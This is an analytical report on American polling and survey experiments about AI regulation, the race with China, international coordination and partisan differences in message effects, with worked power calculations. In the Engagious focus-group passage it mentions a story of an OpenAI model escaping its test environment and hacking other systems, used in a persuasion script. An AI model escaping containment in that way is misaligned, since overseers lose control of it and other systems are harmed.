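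In the RAND survey, valuing American leadership went together with support for both national and shared control of advanced AI. Sargent and colleagues found that each extra point of importance respondents gave American leadership was associated with about 18% higher odds of trusting a multinational partnership to operate advanced AI, and about 26% higher odds of trusting the US government to do so, rather than answering "none of the above".

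Whether poll respondents favor strategic advantage also depends on the alternative they are offered. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked which goal mattered more in AI policy. Seventy-one percent chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Opponents of regulation usually argue that America keeps its advantage through this freedom. Most respondents treated the two as separate goals, and some may have thought that protecting the advantage requires controls on companies.

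Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a March 2026 poll with a similar message. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that wants copyright protection against AI companies, commissioned the poll. More respondents supported guardrails and copyright protection than agreed that it is important for America to lead China in technology. But respondents could agree with all of these statements, so the ranking doesn't show which one they would give up.

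Toscano and Stone compared pro-industry and critical messages by asking voters to rate unattributed quotations from public figures, shown in random order. They published the results in January 2026 for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes blocking state AI laws. Thirty-five percent agreed with a statement by David Sacks that the country must do everything it can to "help our companies win", including removing red tape, and 21% disagreed. A call by Pope Leo XIV for AI developers to cultivate moral discernment drew the most agreement, at 60%.

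Removing the names avoids one problem of the 2018 experiment, which attached each argument to a particular speaker. But everyone rated all the quotations, so this was not a randomized test of persuasion, even though the order was random. Toscano and Stone learned which messages people like, but a message can be popular without changing anyone's view of regulation. The Sacks quotation also did not mention China, and that omission might have made it more or less popular.

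### Slowing down together and giving up control

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes new ways of governing AI, found that support for slowing AI shrinks once other countries are involved. It takes no corporate donations and argues for a larger role for independent experts. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), a firm surveyed 2,036 people for Fathom from January 29 to February 4. Fathom asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, in several ways:

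- 83% supported slowing AGI development until people understand the risks better, with no cost mentioned.
- 47% supported international cooperation, and 34% did when it would require the United States to cede control.
- In a choice between two positions, 49% preferred international coordination on AGI and 41% preferred that the United States keep full control of its AI.

Many people could have given both answers consistently, even though the answers seem to conflict. Someone may support a slowdown but reject international coordination because they want Congress to make American companies slow down without giving other governments a say in how they do it. Others may support a slowdown only because they imagine everyone will slow down, and may have doubts when a question reminds them that this would require an agreement.

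The format of the questions also matters. Agreeing that a dangerous technology should wait until people understand it requires no sacrifice. Mentioning ceded control adds a loss, and "full control" makes the American alternative sound attractive. But people who have to choose between two positions can't reject both, so some who were reluctant to give up American control for coordination may still have preferred coordination to the United States acting alone. This could explain why coordination won 49% in the direct choice but only 34% when the question included the loss of control.

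Fathom's *AI Governance* interprets the results as a conflict between governance and American competitiveness. It warns that arguing that governance slows America down could erode agreement between the parties. Its own figures give some reason to doubt this. Support for independent verification of AI "even if it slows innovation" stayed at 86%, so people hardly reacted to the prospect of slower progress. They reacted to the loss of national control, which is a different objection. A treaty could limit what the US government may decide and still leave the country in the lead, while a purely American law could lose that lead without limiting what the government may decide.

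Fox News (2026) found an even closer division in a survey of 1,002 registered voters, which a Democratic and a Republican polling firm conducted from May 15 to 18. Fifty-one percent wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently.

The AI Policy Institute's June survey had a clearer result, with 55% in favor of working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% opposed. Respondents first read arguments from both sides, including the objection that adversaries "like China continue developing AI without restrictions". But the supporters' arguments referred to coordinating with allies, so the 55% supported standards even though China would not be part of them. The poll therefore doesn't measure support for an agreement with China.

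The published party splits show larger gaps on national leadership and independence than on domestic safety rules:

| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup) | 88% | 79% |
| Focus on safety review over helping companies develop AI quickly (AI Policy Institute, 2026) | 74% | 62% |
| Restrict sharing AI with China and other adversaries (AI Policy Institute, 2026) | 61% | 72% |
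| Call US leadership in AI extremely or very important (Pew) | 34% | 54% |
| Work with other countries on shared safety standards (AI Policy Institute, 2026) | 55% | 49% |
| Coordinate with other countries instead of acting independently (Fox News) | about 60% | about 40% |

Majorities of both parties favor safety rules, and the parties take opposite sides only when the alternative to coordination is independence. Fathom found the same pattern, with Republicans the only group that preferred national control. Each gap was measured under one wording, so these results do not show whether a rivalry message affects the parties differently.

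A poll of Republicans shows how much describing an agreement differently can affect support for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that advocates mandatory testing of advanced AI, commissioned Morning Consult to survey 750 Republican voters from May 8 to 10, 2026, for its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). Respondents read that Trump could sit down with China and "force them to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence". The rules would keep terrorists from using AI for attacks, keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and ensure that "America, not China, sets the global standard". Seventy-seven percent supported negotiating such an agreement and 9% opposed it.

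A week later, about six in ten Republicans in the Fox News poll wanted the United States to act independently. They may not have changed their minds, since coordination suggests compromise with other countries, while the agreement with China involved a president they trusted, a list of appealing terms and an American victory. The agreement would also give the United States control over China's AI without Americans giving up any control of their own.

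In the group's press release, *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, Rocco says only that 77% supported the idea of Trump negotiating AI rules directly with China, leaving out the assumption that China would accept American rules. The poll is still evidence that most Republicans don't object to an AI agreement simply because China is part of it, but it can't show how many would accept one that also restricted the United States.

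Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they heard arguments for and against AI safety rules. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

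Like people who make the race argument, they worried about rules that bind only Americans, but they concluded that an agreement should bind China too. Their reasoning may explain how people who distrust China can still favor an agreement, since a binding commitment does not depend on trust alone.

Engagious does not give the number of participants or name a client in its summary, and focus groups are too small to estimate how common a view is. The firm was also looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and participants heard a lot about the dangers of AI. Conservatives had found warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of AI companies unconvincing in July, so in August Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others. The firm says the new script worked much better, but other parts of it had also changed, and Engagious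 did not randomly assign people to the two versions.

A pollster could find out how common the conservative men's reasoning is by asking people who distrust China to choose between no agreement and one with inspectors in both countries' data centers.

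## Whether rivalry messages work differently on Republicans and Democrats

No experiment appears to have shown that a rivalry message about AI affects Republicans and Democrats differently, and few could have detected such a difference. The best evidence comes from two experiments on the threat from China in general. Warnings about China mostly increased support for tougher policies in both parties, but the size of the increase in each party seems to have depended on who gave the warning.

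### Starting gaps and differences in effect

In the April 2026 poll that Swartz describes, Republicans were more opposed than Democrats to stricter AI rules, but that gap in views may have existed before the pollster mentioned China. The party difference in effect is the treatment effect among Republicans minus the treatment effect among Democrats. The invented figures below on support for AI regulation show how easy it is to confuse this difference with a gap in views.

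| | Republicans, control → message | Democrats, control → message | Party difference in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effects | 50% → 42% (−8) | 70% → 62% (−8) | 0 |
| Unequal effects | 62% → 42% (−20) | 62% → 62% (0) | −20 |

In both rows, 42% of the Republicans and 62% of the Democrats who read the message support regulation. A pollster who asked only a question that mentions China would therefore find the same 20-point gap in either case. The gap already existed before the message in the row with equal effects, but the message created it in the row with unequal effects. Researchers need a control group with members of both parties to tell the two cases apart.

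### How many people it takes to find a party difference

Suppose 500 people read a message and 500 serve as the control group, each group is half Republican and half Democratic, and support is near 50%. The standard error of the overall effect is √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or about 3.2 percentage points. Within one party, each group has only 250 people, so the standard error of that party's effect is about 4.47 points. Because both parties' effects are uncertain, the difference between them has a larger standard error of √(4.47² + 4.47²), or about 6.3 points.

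An estimated party difference would have to reach about 12 points (1.96 standard errors) to be statistically significant. If the true difference were exactly that large, the estimate would fall short of 12 points half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the usual target, the true difference would have to be roughly 18 points (about 2.8 standard errors). The same study would have an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect half that size, 9 points.

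Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving one takes four times as many people. Detecting a party difference of 9 points would therefore take about 2,000 people per group instead of 500. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) gives figures with the same two-to-one ratio for a planned trial that has no rivalry message but asks people to reflect on their economic or cultural identity before they answer questions about AI policy. With 600 participants, Wang expects to detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations between two treatments, but a difference in effect between two identity groups only if it reaches 0.56.

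Real party differences may well be smaller than the overall effect, which makes the problem worse. If a message lowered support by 8 points among Republicans and 4 among Democrats, the average effect would be 6 points and the party difference 4. Detecting the average effect would take about 1,100 people per group, while detecting the party difference would take about 9,800 per group. These figures don't include independents.

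Researchers and journalists sometimes skip this arithmetic and test each party separately, which can lead them to conclude without good evidence that a message works only on one party. Suppose a study of the original size finds a drop of 10 points among Republicans and 6 among Democrats. The Republican drop is statistically significant and the Democratic one is not, but the two drops differ by only 4 points, with a standard error of 6.3, so the study has found no reliable difference between the parties.

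### A warning from experts or from Trump

In a June 2019 experiment, published in 2021, the political scientist Rachel Myrick tested whether external threats unite or divide Americans. A fifth of the 2,500 adults were in the control group. The others read a summary of a real intelligence assessment, which said that the risk of conflict with China was the highest since the Cold War. It listed China's military and economic expansion, its spying and its ability to disrupt American power grids. Myrick told half of these readers that the report came from nonpartisan experts. She told the other half that it came from the Trump administration and showed them a picture of Trump.

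In the control group, Republicans rated the threat from China at 4.7 on a 1-to-7 scale, and Democrats rated it at 4.2. Among people who read the experts' version, the gap between the parties was about a third as large. Among those who read the Trump version, it was twice as large as in the control group, because Republicans had become more worried and Democrats had not.

Myrick also asked whether using military force against China would be acceptable. Reading the report raised support for force, and the Trump version widened the gap between the parties by about nine percentage points, roughly doubling it. Myrick concluded that new threats would probably divide Americans further. But the control group had only about 200 people from each party, so the standard error of a change in the gap is around five points, and a nine-point increase could be due to chance.

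### The same warning with Biden added

In *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, Yeung and Xu (2025) repeated Myrick's experiment in September 2023, adding the Biden administration as a third messenger. They recruited 4,006 adults and analyzed the 3,335 who identified with or leaned toward a party, about 830 in each of four groups. They registered their plan in advance.

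Their text made three claims from both administrations' intelligence reports: that China was building a military to offset American superiority, that it was stealing information and had become the top threat to American "technological competitiveness", and that it used subsidies and trade policy to favor its own companies. The second and third claims resemble a rivalry message about AI. Readers then wrote a few sentences about the report, while the control group read and wrote nothing.

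Every respondent rated four policies on a five-point scale. The table gives the treatment effects by party. Each Democratic figure is the sum of two estimates from Yeung and Xu's appendix.

| Policy | Party | Biden's warning | Trump's warning | Experts' warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand military spending | Republicans | +0.18 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| | Democrats | +0.12 | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| Restrict scientific exchange with China | Republicans | +0.05 | +0.13 | +0.06 |
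| | Democrats | +0.29 | +0.15 | +0.24 |
| Reduce trade with China, even at a cost to consumers | Republicans | +0.06 | +0.21 | +0.07 |
| | Democrats | +0.18 | +0.09 | +0.28 |
| Subsidize companies in strategic industries | Republicans | +0.20 | +0.31 | +0.19 |
| | Democrats | +0.20 | +0.17 | +0.34 |

All 24 effects are positive. Neither party turned against a policy when the warning came from the other party's administration, Trump's for Democrats and Biden's for Republicans. One strong Democrat wrote of not trusting much from the Trump administration, "but I do find this report credible." Yeung and Xu conclude that the two parties moved largely in parallel, whichever administration issued the warning.

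In the control group, Republicans were 0.4 to 0.5 points more supportive than Democrats of the first three policies. This starting gap is larger than any effect in the table, but it is not evidence that the messages affected the two parties differently.

The warnings did not measurably raise anyone's rating of the threat from China. Yeung and Xu suspect a ceiling effect, since the control group already averaged 5.1 among Democrats and 5.7 among Republicans on the seven-point scale. But then it is unclear why support for the policies rose. The text may have brought a familiar threat to mind just before people answered, which would make this a fairly pure framing effect. The writing task may have added to the effect, because only people who had read a warning wrote down their thoughts about China.

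The "largely in parallel" finding is also weaker than it sounds. The standard error of each party difference is about 0.11 or 0.12, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.32 points or more. The average effect in the table is about 0.17. If one party had responded twice as strongly as the other, the experiment would usually have missed the difference.

One of the 12 party differences was statistically significant. Biden's warning raised support for restricting scientific exchange by 0.24 points more among Democrats than among Republicans, which brought the parties closer together. But with 12 comparisons, there is close to an even chance of at least one false positive. In the next strongest result, Trump's warning raised support for military spending by 0.20 points more among Republicans. Chance would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time.

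### How far the two experiments disagree

Myrick found that a warning from Trump pushed the parties apart, but Yeung and Xu found no reliable sign of that. They attribute the difference to timing. They argue that people still disagreed about the threat from China in 2019, so a warning from Trump could sound partisan, but that by 2023 both parties took the threat for granted and found the warning credible whoever gave it.

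Republicans and Democrats were both about a point more worried in the 2023 control group than in Myrick's 2019 control group, though the use of different survey panels may account for some of the rise. The gap between the parties was 0.6 points, slightly larger than the 0.5 in 2019, so "consensus" describes the change only loosely.

Trump's position had changed too. In 2019 he was president and speaking about a current danger, but by September 2023 a warning from "the Trump administration" was more than two years old. Yeung and Xu's questionnaire also contains no picture of him. A weaker reminder of Trump would have less effect on how Republicans and Democrats respond, even if partisanship mattered as much as before.

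The experiments also measured different outcomes. Myrick asked about actions such as military force, while Yeung and Xu asked about milder policies, on which people may be more willing to listen to the other side. Yeung and Xu reject this explanation, partly because the starting gaps were similar in both experiments, at 0.3 to 0.6 points for Myrick's most aggressive policies and 0.4 to 0.5 for three of their own. But as the invented example shows, similar starting gaps don't imply similar party differences in effect.

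In their other, stronger reply, they cite a study of 24 policy issues by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand. Persuasive messages in that study moved Trump-voting Republicans and Biden-voting Democrats by about the same amount, even when readers learned that their own leader held the opposite view.

The two experiments may also disagree less than their authors suggest. Yeung and Xu compare each messenger with the control group, but their estimates also allow a comparison of Trump with the experts. Averaged over the four policies, the effects were:

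| Messenger | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Biden administration | +0.12 | +0.20 |
| Trump administration | +0.22 | +0.11 |
| Nonpartisan experts | +0.13 | +0.26 |

Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats when the warning came from Trump, and about half as far when it came from experts. The shift toward Republicans with the Trump warning appears on all four policies. It is about 0.3 points on both trade and subsidies, more than two and a half times the likely standard error. Myrick also found in 2019 that the experts' version moved Democrats more and the Trump version moved Republicans more.

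Yeung and Xu did not plan or report this comparison, so it needs a new test. It does fit some of what they expected. Their registered plan predicted that a warning from Biden would bring the parties closer together and that one from Trump would drive them apart. They list these predictions in the appendix but not in the article. A cautious reading of both experiments is that a messenger from the other party weakens the effect of a warning about China but does not reverse it.

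Prior exposure might explain why the experts' version moved Democrats more. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home*, a study of television transcripts from 2010 to 2020, found that both CNN and Fox News increasingly portrayed China as a threat. Fox News more often stressed threats to the United States, while CNN focused more on threats to other countries and to international institutions. Many Republicans may therefore have already heard the experts' points. If so, a larger effect among Democrats would mean only that the message was newer to them.

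### Hostility between the parties

Neither experiment supports some commentators' hope that a common enemy would make Americans dislike each other less. Myrick asked people to rate both parties from 0 to 100. In the control group, people rated their own party 53 points higher than the other one, and the warnings reduced this difference by only two or three points, which could be due to chance. Yeung and Xu used the same ratings and also asked about trust in the other party, the character of its supporters, and willingness to have them as friends, neighbors or in-laws. None of these four measures of hostility fell reliably.

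A warning about a foreign threat may need visible agreement between party leaders to reduce hostility. Schwartz and Tierney, in *Us And Them* (2025), found that even a vivid description of a foreign threat did not reduce hostility by itself, but it did when readers also learned that policymakers in both parties agreed about how severe the threat from China was.

One experiment suggests that the attempt can backfire. Disabled World summarizes a study in *Scientific Reports* by Guilbeault and six coauthors, who recruited about 1,700 Republicans and Democrats between October 2019 and January 2020. Some read a Reuters article about Russia, Iran and China conspiring against the United States. The article made Republicans trust Democrats less, but it did not make Democrats trust Republicans less. The summary does not mention a test of the difference between the two effects, so this may be another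 case where the result was significant in only one party.

These results are about feelings toward fellow Americans and don't predict opinions on policy. In 2023, people in both parties became more supportive of the same policies without liking each other any better.

### From policy on China to rules for American companies

None of the policies in the 2023 experiment would restrict American AI companies. The closest is the subsidy for companies in strategic industries, such as energy and telecommunications. Support rose in both parties under every messenger, so a warning about China can probably make both Republicans and Democrats more willing to help American industry. The experiment did not test whether it would also make them more willing to free that industry from safety rules.

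People who are equally worried about China can draw opposite conclusions about regulation, and their parties' leaders may suggest which one to draw. An ArcaMax article describes less regulation as one of the most popular causes that Republicans justify by pointing to the AI race with China. Pew Research Center notes that Joe Biden instead stressed keeping AI away from adversaries such as China so that they could not use it for cyberattacks or military purposes, which implies more control over the technology. A rivalry message could therefore alarm both parties equally but lower support for regulation among Republicans and raise it among Democrats.

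*How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of legislators, found broad support for AI regulation in both parties in the early period of AI policy, even for the more controversial kinds. It attributes this partly to the lack of established party positions. Trump's executive orders have since given Republicans a position to follow, but the Daily Herald reported that some Republican politicians and conservative activists fought his push to block state AI laws, calling it a gift to the technology industry.

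People may be starting to associate AI companies with a political party. The Washington Times (2026) quoted the head of the Harris Poll as saying that the companies' reputations had "all shifted to the right", except for Anthropic's. If Republicans come to see the companies as allies, they may be more willing to believe that rules would hold the country back.

The public has not split in the same way. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, reporting on a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, describes demand for regulation as broadly shared by both parties. A message that changed only Republicans' views would therefore widen a partisan gap that is now small, as in the second row of the invented example.

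### Views of China and the race in 2026

If Yeung and Xu are right that agreement about China explains their result, it matters whether the parties still agree. A survey by American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China, suggests that the parties differ considerably. YouGov interviewed a representative sample of 1,000 registered voters for the survey from May 1 to 5, 2026.

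| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Share calling China a rival or adversary, minus share calling it an ally or potential partner | +24 points | +62 points |
| Prevent Chinese investment in the United States | 43% | 74% |
| Winning the AI race is very important | 21% | 49% |
| AI is not a race | 35% | 19% |
| Prohibit all sales of AI chips to China | 50% | 67% |

Most Democrats in this survey wanted to encourage Chinese investment. The 2023 experiment asked a different question, so these figures don't prove that a consensus has broken down. But if Republicans and Democrats move in parallel only when they share beliefs about China, Yeung and Xu's result may no longer hold.

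A third of Democrats chose the answer that AI is not a race and that "everyone benefits from technological progress". This doesn't necessarily mean they would resist a rivalry message. Some may have chosen it because they like progress, and people who don't yet think of AI as a race have the most room to change their minds.

The parties also differ on which country they think leads in AI. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 43% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans said China was more advanced, while 9% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans said the United States was. A call to "stay ahead" therefore contradicts the beliefs of more Democrats than Republicans.

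Chip sales divide the parties less than investment or the race does, perhaps because a ban appeals to people with different worries. American Compass asked everyone who wanted at least some restrictions which reason for them was most convincing. Among those who favored a total ban, 17% chose the race for AI leadership, while 44% chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian regime. The published results don't divide these answers by party, but they suggest that messages about beating China and about a dangerous technology could reach different people, even when both messages argue for the same policy.

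People who are hostile to China may still want a deal with it. American Compass classed 39% of respondents as "China Hawks" because they saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and all chip sales to China. Of these respondents, 55% wanted Trump to seek a deal with Xi Jinping to increase economic cooperation, and 24% wanted a hard line. Republicans' greater hostility is therefore weak evidence that they would reject an agreement on AI, or that a rivalry message would turn them against one.

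### Party differences in effect in studies of AI

Toscano and Stone came closest to testing the role of party in AI regulation, but their study left out China. They told each respondent about one congressional candidate and randomly varied the candidate's party and position. The candidate wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children, limit state AI laws, or speed up permits for data centers' power plants. Both Trump voters and Harris voters favored candidates who supported liability. Trump voters nationally were roughly neutral about candidates who would limit state laws, although Trump had just ordered a campaign against those laws. This suggests that his voters had not yet adopted his position. Respondents read no argument about the race with China, so the study doesn't show how Republicans or Democrats would react to one.

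The other AI studies don't show whether rivalry messages affect Republicans and Democrats differently. Zhang and Dafoe's experiment and the crisis scenarios had too few people from each party to compare effects, and the 2024 before-and-after poll had no control group. Lundgren and Tallberg found little difference by ideology, but they varied policies rather than messages.

Existing evidence does not establish whether a rivalry message about AI affects Republicans and Democrats differently. The experiments on China make it more likely than not that members of both parties would move in the same direction on policies aimed at China. That prediction is much less certain for rules on American companies, because the parties' leaders have drawn different lessons from the rivalry with China.

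Testing for a party difference would be expensive but feasible. Researchers could ask everyone about regulation both before and after the message, then adjust for the earlier answer. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.8, this would cut the standard error by 40%, and finding a four-point party difference would take about 3,500 partisans per group instead of 9,800. Researchers would also need to vary the messenger, as Yeung and Xu did.

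## How far the results hold outside the survey

In most of the experiments on rivalry and cooperation, people read one text, saw no reply to it and answered questions a few minutes later. Voters hear the race argument many times, often along with objections, and may vote weeks after last hearing it. Experiments on other messages about technology suggest that around half of an effect can last a week, that opposing arguments can offset each other, and that people can change their opinion without acting on it. None of those experiments tested a rivalry message, so they are only indirect evidence of how one would affect voters.

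### How long an effect lasts

In July 2021, a team of political scientists ran two experiments on whether the US government should break up large technology companies. In the first, 3,816 Americans read two MSNBC-style articles supporting breakups, two Fox News-style articles opposing them, or two articles about grocery shopping. In the second, 3,367 Americans watched a clip from one of the two channels or a clip about cooking. Everyone then chose which of nine companies regulators should break up. About a week later, the researchers asked them again without showing anyone a new message.

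The table shows how each message changed the average number of companies chosen, compared with the groceries or cooking group.

| Message | Effect at once (95% interval) | Effect a week later (95% interval) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles for breakups | +0.17 (+0.03 to +0.31) | +0.24 (+0.05 to +0.44) | All |
| Articles against breakups | −0.21 (−0.34 to −0.07) | Near zero | Almost none |
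| Video for breakups | +0.49 (+0.36 to +0.61) | +0.23 (+0.05 to +0.40) | 47% |
| Video against breakups | −0.31 (−0.44 to −0.18) | −0.11 (−0.29 to +0.06) | 37% |

About half of the initial effect remained, averaged over the four messages. The estimates for individual messages are much less certain. For the video in favor of breakups, the remaining share could be between about 11% and 83%, even ignoring uncertainty in the initial effect. On a broader index of attitudes toward technology companies, none of the effects was still statistically significant after a week. Many people also did not return for the second survey, including more than three in five of those in the first experiment. Those who did return may remember messages better than those who didn't.

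Repetition might make up for this fading, but it is very hard to study. In an earlier experiment on marijuana legalization, the same researchers tried to measure whether a second article adds to the effect of the first. Their estimate for two Fox News articles ranged from about −5 to almost +6 times the effect of one. They calculated that a clear answer would require at least 12,000 people, even if the second article had as large an effect as the first. A survey experiment is therefore unlikely to show how years of hearing about the race with China affect someone's opinions.

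One large preregistered experiment measured the effects of messages about AI after a longer delay. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned people to read either nothing or one of three statements about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. The politician predicted new jobs and promised policies to stay at the cutting edge in the optimistic statement, and predicted job losses and promised to protect workers in the pessimistic one. The balanced statement combined the two.

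All respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with those that could be due to chance in parentheses.

| Statement | All three countries | United States | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −5.7 | (−2.4) | (+0.4) |
| Balanced | +4.0 | (+2.8) | (+0.3) | +8.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +6.3 | (+2.7) | +10.8 |

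About two months later, Battiston and colleagues asked 2,991 of the respondents about their policy views again and found no remaining differences between the groups. But with roughly 750 people per group, the standard error of a difference is about 2.5 points, so the second survey would probably have missed the pessimistic statement's effect if half of it had survived. Between the surveys, Donald Trump also won an election and the German government collapsed, which drew people's attention to other issues.

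A short-lived effect can still matter if the message arrives just before a decision. Opponents of California's SB 1047 asked people to contact their representatives while the bill was pending, so people did not need to remember the argument for two months.

### When people hear both sides

The American results in Battiston and colleagues' experiment show that opposing arguments can cancel out. The optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention by 5.7 points, and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.3. The balanced statement, which contained both arguments, raised it by 2.8 points, with an interval from about −1 to +7. A researcher who tested only the balanced statement might have concluded that Americans don't react to arguments about AI and jobs.

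People's earlier beliefs help explain this. At the start of the survey, respondents wrote down how they expected AI to affect jobs. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among those who had been pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement increased worry about job losses mostly among those who had been optimistic. Each argument thus worked mainly on people who had not already accepted it, so a text with both gives each side a reason to move toward the other.

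But opposing arguments do not always cancel out. In Italy, the balanced statement had almost as large an effect as the pessimistic one, perhaps because the warning about jobs was more memorable than the promise of growth. The balanced statement also came from a single politician who promised to address both jobs and growth. Voters usually hear the two sides of the dispute over the AI race from people who disagree, and may side with the speaker they prefer.

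A rivalry message and a cooperation message might interact because both describe a race already under way. Someone who reads both could become more convinced that AI is a matter of national survival without becoming more supportive of either competitive or cooperative policies. Researchers could test this by dividing people into four groups, which would read neither message, only the rivalry message, only the cooperation message, or both. If the effect of reading both differed from the sum of the two separate effects, reading one message would be changing how people respond to the other.

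### A message people already know

If a rivalry message has little effect in 2026, the argument may be weak, or it may have swayed respondents before the survey. A weak argument isn't worth answering, but campaigners might do well to answer one that has already lowered support for regulation.

A rebuttal might distinguish between the two explanations, which showing people the argument again can't do. Suppose a third group reads evidence that safety testing barely slows American companies down. The invented figures below show support for regulation under each explanation.

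| Group | The argument is weak | The argument has already worked |
|---|---|---|
| Reads nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Reads the race argument | 60% | 54% |
| Reads the rebuttal | 60% | 60% |

The race argument may have no measured effect because it is weak or because it had already lowered support for regulation before the survey. A rebuttal would raise support only in the second case. It would have to be limited to the claim about speed, because any mention of accidents or scams could raise support for other reasons. Researchers would also need to ask all respondents whether safety rules would cost America its lead. If the rebuttal changed that belief but not support for regulation, the argument is probably weak. If it changed neither, the rebuttal may have been unconvincing.

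Continuous polling offers a rougher check by tracking whether opinion shifts after a burst of talk about an AI race. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes an automated system that asks American adults every day whether they support further development of AI. By the end of May 2026, it had produced 766 daily estimates from about 8,550 people. With only about 11 people a day, even a comparison of two whole months would have a standard error of nearly four percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Other news in those months could also explain any change.

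### From opinions to petitions

Battiston and colleagues also measured willingness to act by offering respondents three Change.org petitions, which matched the optimistic, balanced and pessimistic statements. In the control group, 45% said they would sign one. That share was 3.0 percentage points lower among people who read the optimistic statement and 3.5 points lower among those who read the balanced one. The pessimistic statement had no reliable effect.

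The balanced statement increased demand for political intervention but reduced willingness to sign a petition about it. Battiston and colleagues found that the drop came from people who had no clear opinion about AI and jobs beforehand. Perhaps hearing about both benefits and dangers made the issue seem too uncertain to take a public position on.

Among Americans, the optimistic and balanced statements each lowered willingness to sign a petition by 5.1 points, and most of the drop was for the pessimistic petition. If messages about rivalry with China work similarly, they could help the industry by discouraging some supporters of regulation from acting, even if few people change their minds. But the optimistic statement was about jobs and growth, and a text about China might anger people into acting.

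The paper's subtitle refers to politicizing AI in general, but the results are narrower, since the pessimistic statement was also political and did not reduce willingness to sign. The results are also about stated intentions, and although about 43% of all respondents said they would sign, only about 3% did. Part of this gap may be because the survey company allowed links to the petitions only at the end of the survey. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so it is unknown whether any statement changed the number of real signatures.

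Even the policy answers were not fully consistent. The optimistic statement made people less likely to say that politicians should intervene, but slightly more likely to choose stronger regulation or the breakup of technology companies from a list of policies. A rivalry message could likewise lead readers to reject government interference in general but still approve a specific safety rule.

### What counts as a large effect

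An experiment from May 2024 gives a benchmark for the effect of a news article. Researchers gave Americans a mock article of a little over 400 words about either the benefits or the risks of AI for health care, jobs, public safety and education. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Everyone answered on scales from 1 to 7.

Readers of the article about risks expected worse effects from AI than the control group did, by 0.80 points, but rated federal regulation only 0.21 points more important. The article about benefits improved expectations by 0.40 points and did not detectably change views on regulation. These results suggest that an article can change people's expectations of AI far more than their views on regulation. Optimism can lower support for regulation in some cases, as Brodeur and colleagues found with a message about AI and the environment.

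The effect on regulation was about 0.12 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparisons between different scales. The 2018 war-risk article changed support for military investment by about 0.16 standard deviations. A rivalry message that changed support for regulation by 0.12 standard deviations would be fairly typical. An experiment would need roughly 1,100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, more than twice as many as Zhang and Dafoe had.

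Even this benchmark may overstate an article's effect on the public. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article's page, but the control group had no article to read. The control group had 1,330 people in the end, and the two article groups had 829 and 877. If the groups started out the same size, more than a third of the people assigned an article are missing from the comparison. The more patient readers who remained may have held different views from the start.

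Battiston and colleagues required even more attention by making respondents correctly answer questions about the statement before they could continue. Among those who made fewer than three mistakes, the effects were about twice as large as in the full sample. People who scroll past an advertisement give it far less attention.

People often encounter the race argument as a slogan, which may affect their opinions less than an article would. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested one-sentence messages in a national survey. Support for developing AI was 58% without a message, 59% after a sentence about AI solving the world's problems, and 55% after one that mentioned the possible end of humanity.

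### What has changed since 2018

Zhang and Dafoe's respondents read that governments were investing in AI for cyber operations. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and would not be released to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe this announcement as the turning point for efforts to restart talks with China. A warning about AI and cyberattacks may now sound more credible than in 2018, but less of it is new to readers.

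Many Americans are worried about AI before they read any message. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 48.6% of 2,519 adults surveyed in October 2025 considered AI very or extremely risky for society. The public already thought in 2018 that powerful AI could arrive soon. According to GovAI (2019), they put the chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years at 54%, where the term roughly means machines that outperform people at most economically useful tasks.

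Cooperation with China has changed the most since 2018, when respondents rated an effort that hardly existed. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI, but the United States sent technical experts while China sent mostly political officials, and the talks turned to trade disputes. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which is directly relevant to the accident described in the war-risk article.

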